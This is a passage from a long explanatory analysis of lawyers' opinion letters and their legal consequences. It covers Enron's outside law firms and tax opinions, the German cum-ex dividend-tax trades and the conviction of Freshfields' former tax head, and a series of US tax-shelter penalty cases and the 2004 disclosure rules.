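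He applied that standard to three kinds of claim. The first was ordinary negligence, meaning that the lawyers fell short of what a reasonably prudent lawyer would have done. The second rested on Texas Rule 1.12, a professional rule for lawyers whose client is an organization. If such a lawyer learns that an officer is breaking a legal duty to the organization in a way likely to injure it substantially, and the matter falls within the lawyer's work, the lawyer must take reasonable steps to remedy it, which may include going to the board. The third, and the hardest to prove, was aiding and abetting the officers' misconduct, which required substantial help with the wrongdoing and actual knowledge of it rather than suspicion.

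Batson concluded that a fact-finder could hold Vinson & Elkins liable on any of these theories. He cited the firm's true-issuance letters, its Sundance opinion, its tax opinions, and its work on hedges that had no economic substance. He also cited a year-end loan that Enron reported as cash from operations.

The documents he quotes against Andrews & Kurth, another Texas firm, are more specific. Enron came to prefer that firm for FAS 140 deals and paid it about $29 million from 1997 to 2001. The firm worked on 28 of the deals and delivered at least 24 opinions on true sale, true issuance and related questions. Enron ended 15 of the 28 early by repaying the loan and taking back the asset.

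In a November 1998 file note on the first deal, an Andrews & Kurth lawyer recorded an Enron lawyer's assurance that there would never in practice be a sale to an outsider. In December 1999 the firm asked Enron whether it mattered that Enron might already intend to repay early when it made the transfer. Batson found no sign that Enron answered. He thought the firm had treated the question as one for the accountants, although it called for a legal conclusion.

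In May 2001 an Enron employee asked Andrews & Kurth to comment on a memo about how the deals ended. According to the memo, early repayment was "always" the planned way out, but the plan did not appear in any deal document, and could not, "for financial accounting and legal opinion purposes". The firm sent back comments. By then it had been writing opinions on these deals for more than two years. The memo is strong evidence of what the firm knew in 2001, but weaker evidence of what it knew when it signed the earlier letters.

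Both firms denied wrongdoing. John Villa, who represented Vinson & Elkins, told the ABA Journal that Batson had been careful not to conclude that the firm committed malpractice. He said Batson had only identified claims that could reach a jury, "ignoring any evidence to the contrary". This describes the standard fairly, though Batson did acknowledge contrary evidence and listed the defences. The lawyer for Andrews & Kurth called its work "exceptional" and said the criticisms fell well short of proof.

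The lawyers could also argue that they owed their duties to Enron, while an auditor also owes duties to the public, and that they ordinarily had to follow the decisions of Enron's officers. They denied knowing of any wrongdoing by those officers, and Enron's board had approved many of the deals. Because Enron's own officers had taken part in the misconduct, a court might count their fault against Enron and reduce or bar its claims. Vinson & Elkins also gave Batson supporting opinions from law professors and practitioners.

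Lawyers accused of failing to stop an unwise deal can reasonably answer that they deferred to the client's officers. That answer is weak if a lawyer gives a true-sale opinion knowing that a required business purpose is missing, because the opinion is the lawyer's own conclusion.

### Sherron Watkins's warning

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, about the company's accounting. She told him not to have Vinson & Elkins investigate because the firm had written true-sale opinions on some of the deals and so had a conflict of interest. Enron gave the job to Vinson & Elkins, with help from Andersen.

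Much of Watkins's concern was about the Raptors, four entities that Enron used to hedge its investments. A hedge should pay out when an investment falls in value, but the Raptors' main asset was Enron's own stock. Enron's head of research, Vincent Kaminski, later compared the arrangement to insuring a house with one's wife. Vinson & Elkins had represented Enron on the Raptors, and Batson found evidence that the firm's lawyers had shared some of her concerns.

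Max Hendrick, a partner at the firm, reported its results in a letter of 15 October 2001 to James Derrick, Enron's general counsel and a former Vinson & Elkins partner. Baird and Picker (2002) reproduce the letter in *Understanding Enron's Transactions II*, their materials for a law school class. The firm and Enron had agreed that the firm would not second-guess Andersen's accounting or analyse every deal in detail, and would consider only whether Watkins had raised new facts that justified a wider investigation. The firm concluded that she had not, but warned that the deals looked bad and might lead to litigation.

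Watkins had complained mainly about the accounting, so the review left out most of what she wanted checked. The firm might have answered the remaining question honestly, much as a true-issuance opinion might be correct. A preliminary review can also be a sensible first step, and the client had agreed to its limits.

The firm's position was weaker on its conflict of interest. Batson concluded that Vinson & Elkins had not fully disclosed its role in the deals under review or its own earlier concerns about them. Derrick had not found out how deeply the firm was involved. Enron therefore agreed to let its own lawyers conduct a limited review without knowing all the reasons against using them.

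On 16 October, the day after the letter's date, Enron announced after-tax charges of $1.01 billion, of which $544 million came from closing the Raptors. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. At the 2006 criminal trial of Lay and the former chief executive Jeffrey Skilling, Hendrick defended the review. Graczyk reports in *Outside law firm probed complaints* that Hendrick testified that many of Watkins's concerns came from office gossip and footnotes in financial reports. Footnotes were a reasonable source, since Enron had to disclose its dealings with Fastow's funds in them.

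### Tax opinions that produced accounting profit

Enron also bought tax opinions, but unlike Jenkens's clients, it didn't need a deduction on its current return, because its tax returns for 1996 to 2000 showed losses of nearly $5 billion. Philip Cook, who led the examiner's tax team, told the Senate Finance Committee on 21 October 2003 that Enron wanted to count the value of deductions it might take years later as current profit. *Written Testimony of Philip C. Cook* (2003) describes 11 such deals between 1995 and 2001, which had added $886.5 million to Enron's reported net income by September 2001.

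In one such deal, called Teresa, Enron put its Houston headquarters building into a partnership with the bank that had promoted the deal, and the partnership leased the building back to Enron. Years later the partnership would return the building, and Enron would claim that the building's cost for tax purposes had risen by more than $1 billion. At the 35% corporate tax rate then in force, deducting an extra $1 billion would save $350 million in future taxes. Accounting rules let a company record such a future saving at once if the tax position would probably hold up.

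In the meantime, Teresa cost Enron about $131 million in extra tax from 1997 to 2001, by Cook's estimate. Over nearly the same period, it raised Enron's reported net income by $229 million. Batson concluded that the deal had no business purpose apart from its tax and accounting results.

Enron needed the lawyers because of the word "probably." A "more likely than not" opinion was too weak, so Enron and Andersen generally relied on a "should" opinion. Enron's profit therefore depended on "should," one of the least precise words on the scale. Cook said that tax advisers generally take it to mean a 70% to 90% chance of success, while Wood LLP puts it at 60%, which is much harder to call probable.

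William McKee, a leading expert on partnership tax, wrote the Teresa opinions while he was a partner at King & Spalding. Batson called their conclusions "very aggressive" and expected the IRS to attack the deal as a sham without a business purpose, according to Law Journal Newsletters. He spent about 20 pages on a later opinion that McKee wrote at his new firm, McKee Nelson, for a deal called Cochise. Batson argued that one of its central theories had no direct support in case law and conflicted with Treasury regulations.

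McKee replied that Batson had challenged a single technical issue in Cochise. McKee had reviewed the criticism, he said, and still stood by the opinion. He said of Teresa, "I continue to believe that it is correct." Batson's comments on Teresa were about how courts would view the deal's purpose, and an aggressive opinion can still be correct. But a letter that puts the odds of success at 70% or more needs a good answer to a likely attack on the whole deal.

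The fees are also in dispute. Law Journal Newsletters gives Batson's figure of $2 million for the opinions on the two deals, and Cook mentioned fixed fees of up to $1 million for a single deal. McKee said his firm had charged by the hour for Cochise. Fixed or hourly fees would have given a lawyer less reason to approve a deal than Jenkens's percentage fee did.

Enron relied on a small group of law firms, some of which had also worked for the banks promoting its deals. Akin Gump helped Bankers Trust develop a deal called Steele before writing the tax opinion on it for Enron. The firm concluded that a key tax position "should" succeed, while Batson thought the IRS would more likely than not reject it. Akin Gump said that both clients had given informed consent, and that it had not advised on the accounting because other firms were handling it. Cook testified that some firms represented Enron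 in one deal and the promoting bank in the next.

Staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, which advises Congress on tax, reported the same pattern in February 2003. According to The Lawyer's *Congress slams Enron advisers over tax*, they wrote that Enron chose from "the same small pool of outside advisers", and that an adviser who was not acting for Enron sometimes acted for the promoter. They called the relationships incestuous. Under *Neonatology*, a taxpayer who relies on a promoter's adviser may lose protection from penalties. Enron faced less of that risk because it had not yet claimed most of the deductions.

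Enron also went ahead with a deal when the legal opinion was more candid about the risk. In June 2001, in a deal known as Slapshot, Chase used a $1.4 billion sham loan to give an Enron affiliate in Canada extra tax deductions. A Canadian law firm warned in its opinion that the tax authority was very likely to discover the deal and challenge it. Enron told the Senate subcommittee that its affiliates had claimed $124.9 million of deductions.

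Courts never decided whether most of Enron's tax opinions were correct. The deductions were generally due in future years, and Enron's bankruptcy meant it would never claim them.

### What the firm paid and what it answered for

Vinson & Elkins agreed in 2006 to pay Enron's bankruptcy estate $30 million to settle the estate's claims, which was less than a fifth of what Enron had paid the firm over five years. Shareholders had also sued the firm in 2002, alleging that it took part in manipulations that inflated Enron's results, but they dropped it from their class action in 2007. Neither outcome settled whether the firm's opinions were proper.

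In a 2005 Texas Law Review article, *The Limits of Lawyering*, the Duke law professor Steven Schwarcz argued for limits on lawyers' responsibility for how accountants use their opinions on asset transfers. Lawyers had long written these opinions mainly for the parties to the deal, and accountants had come to use them to decide whether the deal counted as debt. Schwarcz held that lawyers are responsible for their legal conclusions, while deciding what investors should be told is mainly the job of the company and its accountants. Otherwise, he argued, lawyers would have to police accounting judgments they are not trained to make, and ordinary deals that need such opinions would become harder to complete.

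Steven Collins, the general counsel of Batson's law firm, had already argued the opposite in the ABA Journal. He accepted that a lawyer can often work on one part of a deal without harm. But he argued that Enron's documents described its deals in ways that didn't match their economic substance, and that a lawyer who becomes aware of such a problem "cannot simply continue what he's doing and ignore it".

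Schwarcz's and Batson's positions conflict most when the lawyer knows how others will use the letter. Schwarcz's division of labour between lawyers and accountants would be a good defence if Vinson & Elkins had believed that Andersen understood the limits of a true-issuance opinion. But Batson presented evidence that the firm knew its letters missed the critical issues and that Andersen relied on them anyway. Andersen's accounting training would not have made up for this, because the gap was in the legal advice.

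Dividing responsibility between lawyers and accountants can also leave some questions unexamined. Robert Rasmussen, a bankruptcy specialist at Vanderbilt University, told the ABA Journal that lawyers assume a deal is all right because the accountants have approved it, while the accountants assume the same because of the lawyers. If lawyers are responsible only for what they know, they have a reason not to ask. Negligence law partly corrects for this, since a prudent lawyer would sometimes have asked, but a client would have to prove what the lawyer should have asked and when.

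## Freshfields and the German dividend tax trades

In January 2024 a Frankfurt court sentenced Ulf Johannemann, the former global head of tax at the London law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, to prison for his opinion letters. The court decided what he had known, whereas the examiner in Enron's bankruptcy had left that question about the company's lawyers to a jury.

The letters concerned a German share trade called cum-ex, Latin for "with" and "without". Traders traded shares with and then without the right to a dividend to reclaim tax nobody had paid. dpa-AFX's *Cum-Ex-Kronzeuge kommt nicht ins Gefängnis* (2026) dates the trade's peak to 2006–2011 and cites estimates that it cost Germany at least €10 billion. Freshfields was the firm global investment banks in London turned to for advice on the trade, according to Accounting Today's *Ex-Freshfields partner convicted over tax scandal*.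 Its clients included JPMorgan, Merrill Lynch, Barclays and Lehman Brothers.

### One tax payment, two claims

A German company that pays a dividend withholds part of it as tax and sends that to the tax office. The shareholder gets the rest, along with a certificate for the tax. He can credit the withheld tax against his own tax bill, or reclaim it in cash if he owes nothing.

Suppose a share costs €100 just before a €4 dividend, and the tax on the dividend is 25%. A pension fund owns the share.

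1. A short seller, meaning someone who sells shares he does not yet own, sells the share with its dividend to a bank for €100. He has a few days to deliver it.
2. The company pays the dividend. It sends €1 to the tax office and €3 to the pension fund, which still owns the share and receives a certificate for €1.
3. Without the dividend, the share is worth €96. The short seller buys it from the pension fund at that price and delivers it to the bank.
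4. The bank paid for a dividend that it did not get, so the short seller pays it €3, the dividend after tax, as compensation. The bank then issues itself a certificate for €1 of tax.
5. The bank sells the share, which goes back to the pension fund for €96. The fund and the bank each claim €1.

| | Receives | Pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension fund | €3 dividend, €96 for the share, €1 tax credit | €96 | +€4, as if it had never traded |
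| Short seller | €100 | €96 and €3 | +€1 |
| Bank | €3 compensation, €96 for the share, €1 tax credit | €100 | €0 |
| Tax office | €1 | €1 to the fund, €1 to the bank | −€1 |

The short seller ends up with the money the tax office pays out, and the bank needs its refund just to break even. The parties therefore shared the profit through futures contracts that they deliberately priced away from the market rate.

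The sums per share were often only cents, so the traders needed volume. BGH (2021), the leading judgment of Germany's highest criminal court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), describes a fund that raised just under €40 million from investors in 2009 and borrowed enough to trade with €782 million. Within weeks it had obtained €60.8 million in tax refunds, about one and a half times what the investors had put in.

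### The gap in the statute

Until 2007 German law did not require anyone to withhold tax on the short seller's compensation payment. From 2007 the law required a German bank that carried out the short seller's order to withhold tax on the payment, as a company does on a dividend. Under this rule, the short seller in the example would have lost his €1 profit, and the tax office would have collected €2 to cover the two €1 credits.

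The new rule had two weaknesses. It bound only German institutions, so a short seller could avoid it by using a foreign bank. Also, one bank had to withhold the tax while another, the buyer's bank, issued the certificate. The legislature, apparently at the banking association's suggestion, had not required the buyer's bank to find out whether its customer had bought from a real owner or a short seller. The buyer's bank could therefore certify tax that no one had withheld.

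The Financial Times reported from Johannemann's trial that his letters said a practice exploiting this design flaw was lawful. Two legal arguments could support that conclusion. The first was that a taxpayer who held a certificate could claim the credit whether or not anyone had withheld the tax. The second was that the buyer became the "economic owner" of the share as soon as he signed the contract, before delivery, so the tax the company had withheld would count for him as well as for the pension fund.

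The second argument had better support. In 1999 the Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court, held that a buyer of exchange-traded shares could become their economic owner before delivery, provided nobody could still take the dividend from him. The BGH (2024) explained that this was also the only argument for crediting tax to the buyer in trades made in 2006, when compensation payments were not yet taxable.

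### The ruling of July 2021

The BGH rejected both arguments on 28 July 2021, in a case about two traders who had arranged cum-ex deals for investment funds and a private bank. A court in Bonn had given both traders suspended sentences and ordered the confiscation of €14 million from one of them and €176.6 million from the bank's parent company. The trader who owed the €14 million appealed only against the confiscation, while the other appealed against his whole conviction. The BGH rejected their appeals and the parent company's.

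The judges called the argument about the certificate *abwegig*, roughly "absurd". The statute allowed a credit only for tax that had been "levied", and it required a certificate in addition to the levy.

The judges considered economic ownership more carefully. In the 1999 case the seller had owned the shares and could pass on the right to the dividend, but a short seller had no such right to pass on. In the example, the pension fund could still vote its share and collect its dividend, whatever the short seller had promised the bank. The judges added that an asset cannot belong exclusively to two people at once. Otherwise a chain of short sales could turn one tax payment into any number of refunds.

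The court gave little weight to the defence that the law had been unclear. The judges cited a tax commentary that lists writers who took the opposite view on certificates, so they knew the question had been disputed. They still thought it "evident" from the structure of the system that a credit requires an earlier levy. The defence was more plausible on ownership, because the Federal Fiscal Court ruling against the cum-ex buyers that the BGH could cite dated only from February 2022, more than ten years after the trade's peak. WirtschaftsWoche's *Cum-Ex-Skandal*, a report on Johannemann's sentencing, still described the legality of such deals as having long been unclear.

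But uncertainty about the law did not excuse the tax returns. Anyone who claimed the credit also told the tax office that someone had withheld the tax, and the court treated this as a false statement of fact. The Bonn court had found that the bank's managers knew, or at least thought it possible, that the bank did not own the shares when the dividend fell due. Under German criminal law, recognising and accepting such a possibility can amount to intent. A manager who knew that the ownership argument might fail, and claimed the money without disclosing the short sales, was therefore in a worse position than one who had never heard of the dispute.

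The court's citation of the commentary does not show whether banks had paid any of the writers who defended the refunds. That matters because an article by a disinterested scholar is better evidence of honest doubt than one a bank has commissioned. The practitioners who defended the reading had money at stake. The best known is Hanno Berger, a German tax lawyer who helped to design the trades and, according to dpa-AFX, remained convinced to the end that he had acted lawfully.

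### The letters for Maple Bank

Maple Bank was the German subsidiary of the Canadian company Maple Financial. Between 2006 and 2009, the bank bought shares around their dividend dates and reclaimed tax on them, while Johannemann wrote opinions that the trades raised no tax problem. The BGH quotes from these letters in its decision on his appeal (BGH 2025).

The letters relied on an assumption about whether buyer and seller had agreed the trades in advance. A bank that happens to buy from a short seller on an anonymous exchange can at least argue that it bought in the ordinary way and did not know where its shares came from. But if the two sides have arranged the trade and will split the refund, the purchase is one step in a plan to collect that refund. In 2014 the Federal Fiscal Court held that economic ownership does not pass when a trade is part of such a prearranged package.

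In his opinion of 15 May 2006, Johannemann assumed that the short sales and Maple's purchases were "not coordinated", and that the two sides did not share the proceeds. In fact the two sides had agreed which shares to trade each day, how many, and at what price, although they carried out the orders at different times and prices. They had also agreed to offset their deliveries, so in 2006 the shares only moved between accounts inside the bank. They split the profit through call options at prices that no independent party would have accepted.

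On 8 March 2007 he wrote that all the transactions, including the options, were at market prices and that the parties did not share the profit. He described the facts the same way in his letters for 2008 and 2009.

On 5 May 2009 the Federal Ministry of Finance tightened the rules for taxpayers who claimed refunds on trades around the dividend date. They now needed a professional, such as an accountant or tax adviser, to confirm that no agreements or short sales lay behind the trades. Johannemann then revised his opinions for 2007 to 2009, and the new versions no longer mentioned short sales. Other professionals signed the confirmation. In the case that the BGH decided in 2021, a firm of tax advisers certified that it knew of no agreements or short sales, though the deals depended on both.

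According to the BGH, Johannemann knew that the assumptions in his letters were false. He knew that Maple received compensation payments and not dividends, that it issued itself certificates for tax that nobody had withheld, and that it would not tell the tax office. He thought it "very likely" that a fully informed tax office would refuse the credit. This explains why he left out the facts, though it does not show that he expected to lose in court. Jenkens & Gilchrist had likewise put false statements about its clients' motives into its letters.

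### The collapse and the conviction

Maple Bank failed in 2016 after it had to set money aside for tax it might owe on its cum-ex deals, which threatened to push its debts above its assets. Freshfields later paid the bank's insolvency administrator €50 million to settle claims over its advice, and agreed to pay €10 million to end the investigation into its work for Maple.

Johannemann left the firm in 2019 and went on trial in September 2023 alongside Maple's former head of trading. Prosecutors called his letters *Gefälligkeitsgutachten*, opinions written as a favour to the client. For months he maintained that he had acted within the law, but he confessed in December after the judges told him to expect a conviction. He said he had turned a blind eye to the deals and failed as a legal adviser.

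On 30 January 2024 the court sentenced Johannemann to three and a half years for aiding tax evasion in four cases. It put the tax loss at €374 million, below the €388 million in the indictment. The presiding judge, Werner Gröschel, did not think the law had been hard to understand. "You can't get twice what you only pay for once," he told Johannemann, adding that any reasonably talented schoolchild could learn this. He also doubted Johannemann's confession, which he thought came from anger at being caught. The former trader, who had confessed at the start and cooperated fully, received a two-year suspended sentence and had to pay almost €2 million.

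The judge's remark is convincing about the double refund as a whole, but less so when applied to every lawyer who defended the ownership argument, since Germany's highest tax court had given that argument a starting point in 1999. The case against Johannemann rested on facts he had misstated, so it did not depend on the law being obvious.

### When an opinion becomes a crime

The BGH dismissed Johannemann's appeal on 7 July 2025 and published its reasons on 16 September. Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-Freshfields Lawyer Loses Appeal Against His Cum-Ex Conviction* (2025) reported that he must serve the sentence.

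The judges reasoned that a lawyer who writes an opinion usually means to advise properly, and does not become an accomplice merely because the letter encourages a client who goes on to commit a crime. In their view, legal opinions cannot simply be sorted into right and wrong, and a lawyer may reach a conclusion that most colleagues reject as long as it is legally defensible.

That protection ends when the lawyer misleads the reader. An opinion can be false if its author deliberately conceals a serious opposing view or good counter-arguments. It can also be false if he knowingly relies on untrue or incomplete facts to reach the result the client wants, for instance by leaving out an agreement between the short seller and the buyer.

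The court upheld the conviction on the second of these grounds. Betriebs-Berater (2025), a German journal for business lawyers, summarised the decision as a finding that the letters contained knowingly false legal advice. This is correct in the court's sense of the term, but it could suggest that Johannemann went to prison for misreading the tax code. The judges did not have to decide whether his reading would have been defensible on the facts he stated.

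A German lawyer therefore still has a good defence for honestly giving a permissive reading of unsettled law, but not for adjusting the facts, however sound the legal analysis.

### Other advisers

The day after it dismissed Johannemann's appeal, the BGH (2025) ruled in one of Berger's cases that courts may confiscate everything a participant received as payment for the crime, even if it exceeds the damage. Berger is serving the heaviest sentences of any adviser discussed here, eight years from a court in Bonn and eight years and three months from one in Wiesbaden. The BGH upheld both, and inSüdthüringen's *Cum-Ex-Akteur Hanno Berger muss im Gefängnis bleiben* reports that his bid for a new trial has failed.

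Kai-Uwe Steck, Berger's former law partner, received a much lighter sentence. He began cooperating with prosecutors in 2016 and told them how banks, funds and short sellers had divided the work. In 2025 the Bonn court gave him a suspended sentence of one year and ten months, although prosecutors had asked for three years and eight months in prison. The BGH upheld the sentence in a decision made public in July 2026. It reasoned that if a large tax loss alone ruled out suspension, future offenders would have less reason to cooperate. Steck must still pay the state more than €12 million.

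Courts have also continued to convict the advisers' clients and business partners. In December 2025 a Frankfurt court imprisoned two former bankers over cum-ex deals by Fortis, another Freshfields client, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-Bankers Convicted Over €45 Million in Fortis Cum-Ex Deals* (2025). In August 2026 the BGH upheld a sentence of three years and nine months for a Luxembourg fund manager who, prosecutors said, had worked with Berger and Steck. Realtid's *Fondchef får fängelse* (2026) reports that he and his associates applied for more than €460 million in refunds on trades in 2011, but the tax office paid out less than €1 million. Prosecutors also charged four former Commerzbank employees in August 2026.

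Johannemann may face further charges. When the Frankfurt court convicted him, prosecutors in Cologne were also investigating him and other former Freshfields lawyers over their work for other banks.

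## How the letters fared in court and how the rules changed

American civil courts usually had to decide whether a client could still use an opinion letter after the tax plan it supported had failed. By then, the letter could protect the client only from the penalty. In six rulings between 2004 and 2011, every tax plan failed, but two clients avoided the penalty.

| Case | Client | Main adviser | Penalty |
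|---|---|---|---|
| Long Term Capital Holdings (2004) | Connecticut hedge fund | King & Spalding | Upheld |
| Klamath (2009) | Two Texas lawyers | Several, including two tax lawyers with no part in the deal | None |
| American Boat (2009) | Towboat owner | Jenkens & Gilchrist | None |
| Stobie Creek (2010) | Door-making family | Jenkens & Gilchrist | Upheld |
| Canal (2010) | Packaging company | PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) | Upheld |
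| 106 Ltd. (2011) | Dallas recruiter | His personal lawyer | Upheld |

### Two clients of Jenkens & Gilchrist

David Jump owned grain businesses and a fleet of towboats on the Mississippi. In 1998 one of his boats hit a bridge in St. Louis, and its loose barges struck a floating casino with 2,000 people aboard. A disaster would have cost him far more than his insurance covered, so he asked Erwin Mayer, who had planned his estate two years earlier, how to separate the boats from his other businesses. Mayer created a new company for them and added a tax shelter based on short sales, which raised the tax basis of 18 towboats from $3.3 million to $31.6 million. Mayer, by then at Jenkens & Gilchrist, also wrote the opinion letter.

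The government argued that the letter's statements about business purpose and expected profit were shams, and that Jenkens often wrote such letters from a template. The trial judge still excused Jump, finding that he had gone to a lawyer who knew his businesses, for a real business reason, and had no reason to think the advice was wrong (Kanne 2009, *American Boat Company, LLC v. United States of America*). Two accounting firms had raised no objection. The appeals court saw merit in some of the government's arguments but let the ruling stand, which saved Jump's side about $504,000, or 40% of a $1.26 million underpayment.

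A stricter judge might have decided differently. Jump had bought a similar shelter from Mayer in 1996, and his accountants at Deloitte told him they had used the same strategy for other clients.

The Welles family, owners of the door maker in *Stobie Creek*, were about to make a taxable gain of $450 million. According to the Journal of Accountancy, their longtime attorney suggested the Jenkens shelter at their request. The Court of Federal Claims upheld the penalties in 2008, and the appeals court agreed in 2010. In *Stobie Creek Inv. LLC. v. US* (2010), available on FindLaw, the appeals judges found that the family could not reasonably rely on professionals who were promoting and carrying out the shelter. They added that neither a long relationship with an adviser nor the adviser's reputation made such reliance reasonable.

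In both cases, the judges asked what the client knew, or should have known, about the adviser. Appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings on this point only for clear error, so the outcome depended heavily on which judge heard the case first. Neither ruling suggests that Jump's letter was the better one.

### Advice that came too late

Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, claimed a $106 million loss for 1997. The fund had sold preferred stock for $1.1 million and assigned it a tax basis of $107 million. The basis came from leasing deals by a foreign company, which had then put the stock into the fund in return for a partnership interest. King & Spalding, the firm whose partner wrote the Teresa opinions for Enron, advised the fund that the tax treatment "should" succeed.

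In *Long Term Capital Holdings v. United States of America*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut disallowed the fund's loss because the deal lacked economic substance and its steps amounted to a simple sale of the stock to the fund. Judge Janet Bond Arterton held that the fund had not proved it received advice on those points in time. The fund filed its return on 15 April 1998, more than nine months before King & Spalding delivered its written opinion on 27 January 1999. The fund's tax director said he had received the advice orally before filing, but his only record was an e-mail to his own file, written the day before the deadline, which covered how to divide the loss among the partners and not the grounds on which the court disallowed it.

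Arterton then asked whether the written opinion would have helped if it had arrived before the fund filed its return. King & Spalding had written that the fund "instructed" it to assume a business purpose and a reasonable expectation of profit, and the firm did nothing to show that these assumptions were reasonable. It also cited no decisions of the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings governed the fund. She noted that the firm had billed more than $100,000 by the hour and charged a premium of $400,000, so it had time for research.

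Scholes, who led the transaction, had co-written a book on tax strategy that covered economic substance, but the clients' expertise did not help them. The court found no evidence that any other partner had read the opinion, although the partners had discussed the penalty protection that "should" opinions would give. The fund also reported the loss to the IRS as "Net Unrealized Gains", which Arterton took as an attempt to avoid an audit. The Second Circuit affirmed the penalties in 2005.

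The Justice Department welcomed the ruling the day it came out. In *Statement of Eileen J. O'Connor*, O'Connor (2004) said it confirmed that "unreasonable legal opinions will not protect investors from monetary penalties". A law review article, *Taxpayer Civil Penalty Protection*, predicted that if the trend continued, relying on advisers would in many cases no longer protect taxpayers at all.

That prediction went too far, as *Klamath* soon showed. Harold Nix and Charles Patterson, Texas lawyers who had earned enormous fees from tobacco litigation, bought BLIPS, the KPMG shelter built on sham bank loans. Judge Ward disregarded the loans for tax purposes but imposed no penalties. According to the Journal of Accountancy, he noted that the deal came before the IRS announced it was abusive. Klamath, the investment partnership, had also hired an outside law firm to investigate the currency trades,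 and two respected tax lawyers with no connection to the deal. The journal called the approach a possible "road map for avoiding penalties". In 2009 the appeals court upheld the refusal to impose penalties (*Broader Interpretation of Economic Substance Blunts Deductions*, Journal of Accountancy, 2009).

Nix and Patterson bought another shelter in 2001, this time with their law partner Nelson Roach. The IRS had publicly warned in August 2000 that it would disallow losses from such transactions. The new shelter used pairs of currency options whose strike prices differed by three "pips", the smallest unit in which banks quote a currency. The options could make a large profit only if the exchange rate ended inside that gap.

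According to Owen (2014), in *NPR Investments, L.L.C. v. United States of America*, the three men paid the promoter 3% of the losses they expected and their accountant another 1%. These fees totaled $2.6 million, on an investment of $1.625 million. The promoter also paid the accountant $325,000 for the referral, without the clients' knowledge. The men left the partnership forty days after joining it, months before the options expired, which ended any chance of the profit. They obtained written opinions only after leaving, from Sidley Austin, the firm that had written letters for BLIPS.

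The trial judge excused them again, but the appeals court reversed the decision in the partnership's favour, holding that the partnership had not proved reasonable cause. It also set aside the ruling in favour of the three men personally because they had to raise their own defences in a separate proceeding. The same buyers' defence had succeeded in the earlier case but failed in this one, at least at the partnership level. The cases differed in other ways too, but the IRS warning made it much harder for the buyers to claim ignorance.

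### A fee that depended on the answer

Chesapeake, a Virginia packaging company that later renamed itself Canal, wanted to part with its tissue business, not buy a mass-market shelter. An outright sale would have left it with much less after tax, so its subsidiary instead put the business, valued at $775 million, into a joint venture with Georgia-Pacific. The venture borrowed $755.2 million and paid the cash to Chesapeake, which kept a 5% stake through the subsidiary.

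A partner can sometimes receive borrowed money without immediate tax if it bears the risk of the loan. Georgia-Pacific had guaranteed this loan, so PwC advised that Chesapeake's side should promise to reimburse Georgia-Pacific for any principal it had to pay. Georgia-Pacific had not asked for this. The subsidiary that made the promise had other assets worth about 21% of the sum and was free to dispose of most of them.

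David Miller of PwC helped design the deal and then wrote the opinion on it. Chesapeake's board would not close without a "should" opinion, and PwC would collect its fixed fee of $800,000 only if the deal closed. Miller assumed that the promise would be effective and that the subsidiary would keep enough assets. Kroupa (2010) held in *Canal Corp. et al v. Comm* that Miller had "assumed away the very crux" of the question. When asked at trial how he could give a "should" opinion without authority on the point, Miller answered that Chesapeake had requested one.

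Judge Kroupa treated the cash as the proceeds of a sale and upheld a penalty of $36.7 million. She wrote that Chesapeake had "essentially bought an insurance policy". The fee for the opinion was about 2% of the penalty.

TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court 'Misguided' in Accuracy-Related Penalty Decision Involving $800k PWC Flat-Fee Opinion* reported that tax practitioners were troubled by the penalty. Their concern had some basis, because companies in ordinary mergers also make closing conditional on a tax opinion, often from an adviser who has worked on the deal. Kroupa said in a footnote that taxpayers did not need a second opinion but could not rely on an adviser with an inherent conflict they had reason to know about. Her criticism of Miller's assumptions is a sounder basis for the penalty, since the letter would fail on that ground even if PwC had charged by the hour.

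The amounts in *106 Ltd.* were far smaller. David Palmlund, a Dallas recruiter, bought one currency option and sold another at a net cost of $30,000. His partnership then distributed Canadian currency worth $1,400 to his side, with a claimed basis of nearly $3 million. He reported a loss of just over $1 million and saved nearly $400,000 in tax. His personal lawyer, Joe Garza, had proposed the plan and charged $72,000 or $95,000 for it. Garza would have earned nothing if Palmlund had refused, and he promised to refund the fee if the shelter failed.

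Garza's letter had four pages about Palmlund's deal and more than 80 on general topics, and he used a very similar letter for over a dozen other clients. Henderson (2012), in *106 Ltd. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue Service*, upheld the Tax Court's 40% penalty and listed the letter's errors. Garza wrote that Palmlund believed he had a reasonable chance of profit, but Palmlund's banker testified that "the intent was to lose money". Garza also wrote on 30 December 2001 that the partnership did not yet know whether it would have to pay out on the options, although Palmlund had closed them on 4 December.

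Palmlund had checked with the accounting firm that had prepared his returns for more than ten years, as a careful client would. But the firm had worked with Garza on similar deals, and it charged $8,000 for tax returns that normally cost $1,500. The Tax Court called the difference the firm's "cut". Holmes (2011) wrote in the trial ruling, *106 Ltd. v. Commissioner*, that Palmlund "bought into a bad deal to lose money but save on taxes".

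The rule against relying on a promoter lasted, and the D.C. Circuit (2018) restated it. But clients who had independent advice could still avoid penalties. Tax Notes' *Tax Court Sustains FPAA Adjustments in Son-of-BOSS Case* describes a family that lost the tax case but paid no penalty because the member who managed the partnership had relied on independent professionals. In *McNeill v. United States*, a 2017 ruling, a retired nuclear submarine commander was also protected from penalties. An opinion letter could still help a client who could show that he had believed it.

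### New penalties and new rules for opinions

While courts were judging letters years after clients had used them, Congress changed the rules for new deals in the American Jobs Creation Act of October 2004. The act focused on reportable transactions, which taxpayers must disclose to the IRS. These include listed transactions, which the IRS has publicly identified as tax avoidance.

A taxpayer who fails to disclose a listed transaction can owe a penalty of up to $100,000 as an individual or $200,000 as a company, even if the tax treatment is correct. Advisers must report the deals too, and one who doesn't report a listed transaction can lose at least $200,000 or half of the income from it. These rules made it riskier to hope that no auditor would notice. Johnson's illustrative odds favoured the buyer mainly because audits were rare and auditors often missed the shelter, and disclosure makes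 both audits and detection more likely.

The act also created a separate penalty for tax shortfalls on these transactions, set at 20% of the shortfall if the taxpayer has disclosed the transaction and 30% if not. To defend against this penalty, a taxpayer can't use a letter from an adviser who helped organise or sell the deal, was paid for work on it by someone who did, or charges a fee that depends on the tax benefits surviving. Nor can the taxpayer use a letter that rests on unreasonable assumptions. These rules apply however honestly the client trusted the letter, and they would have barred Jump from using Mayer's.

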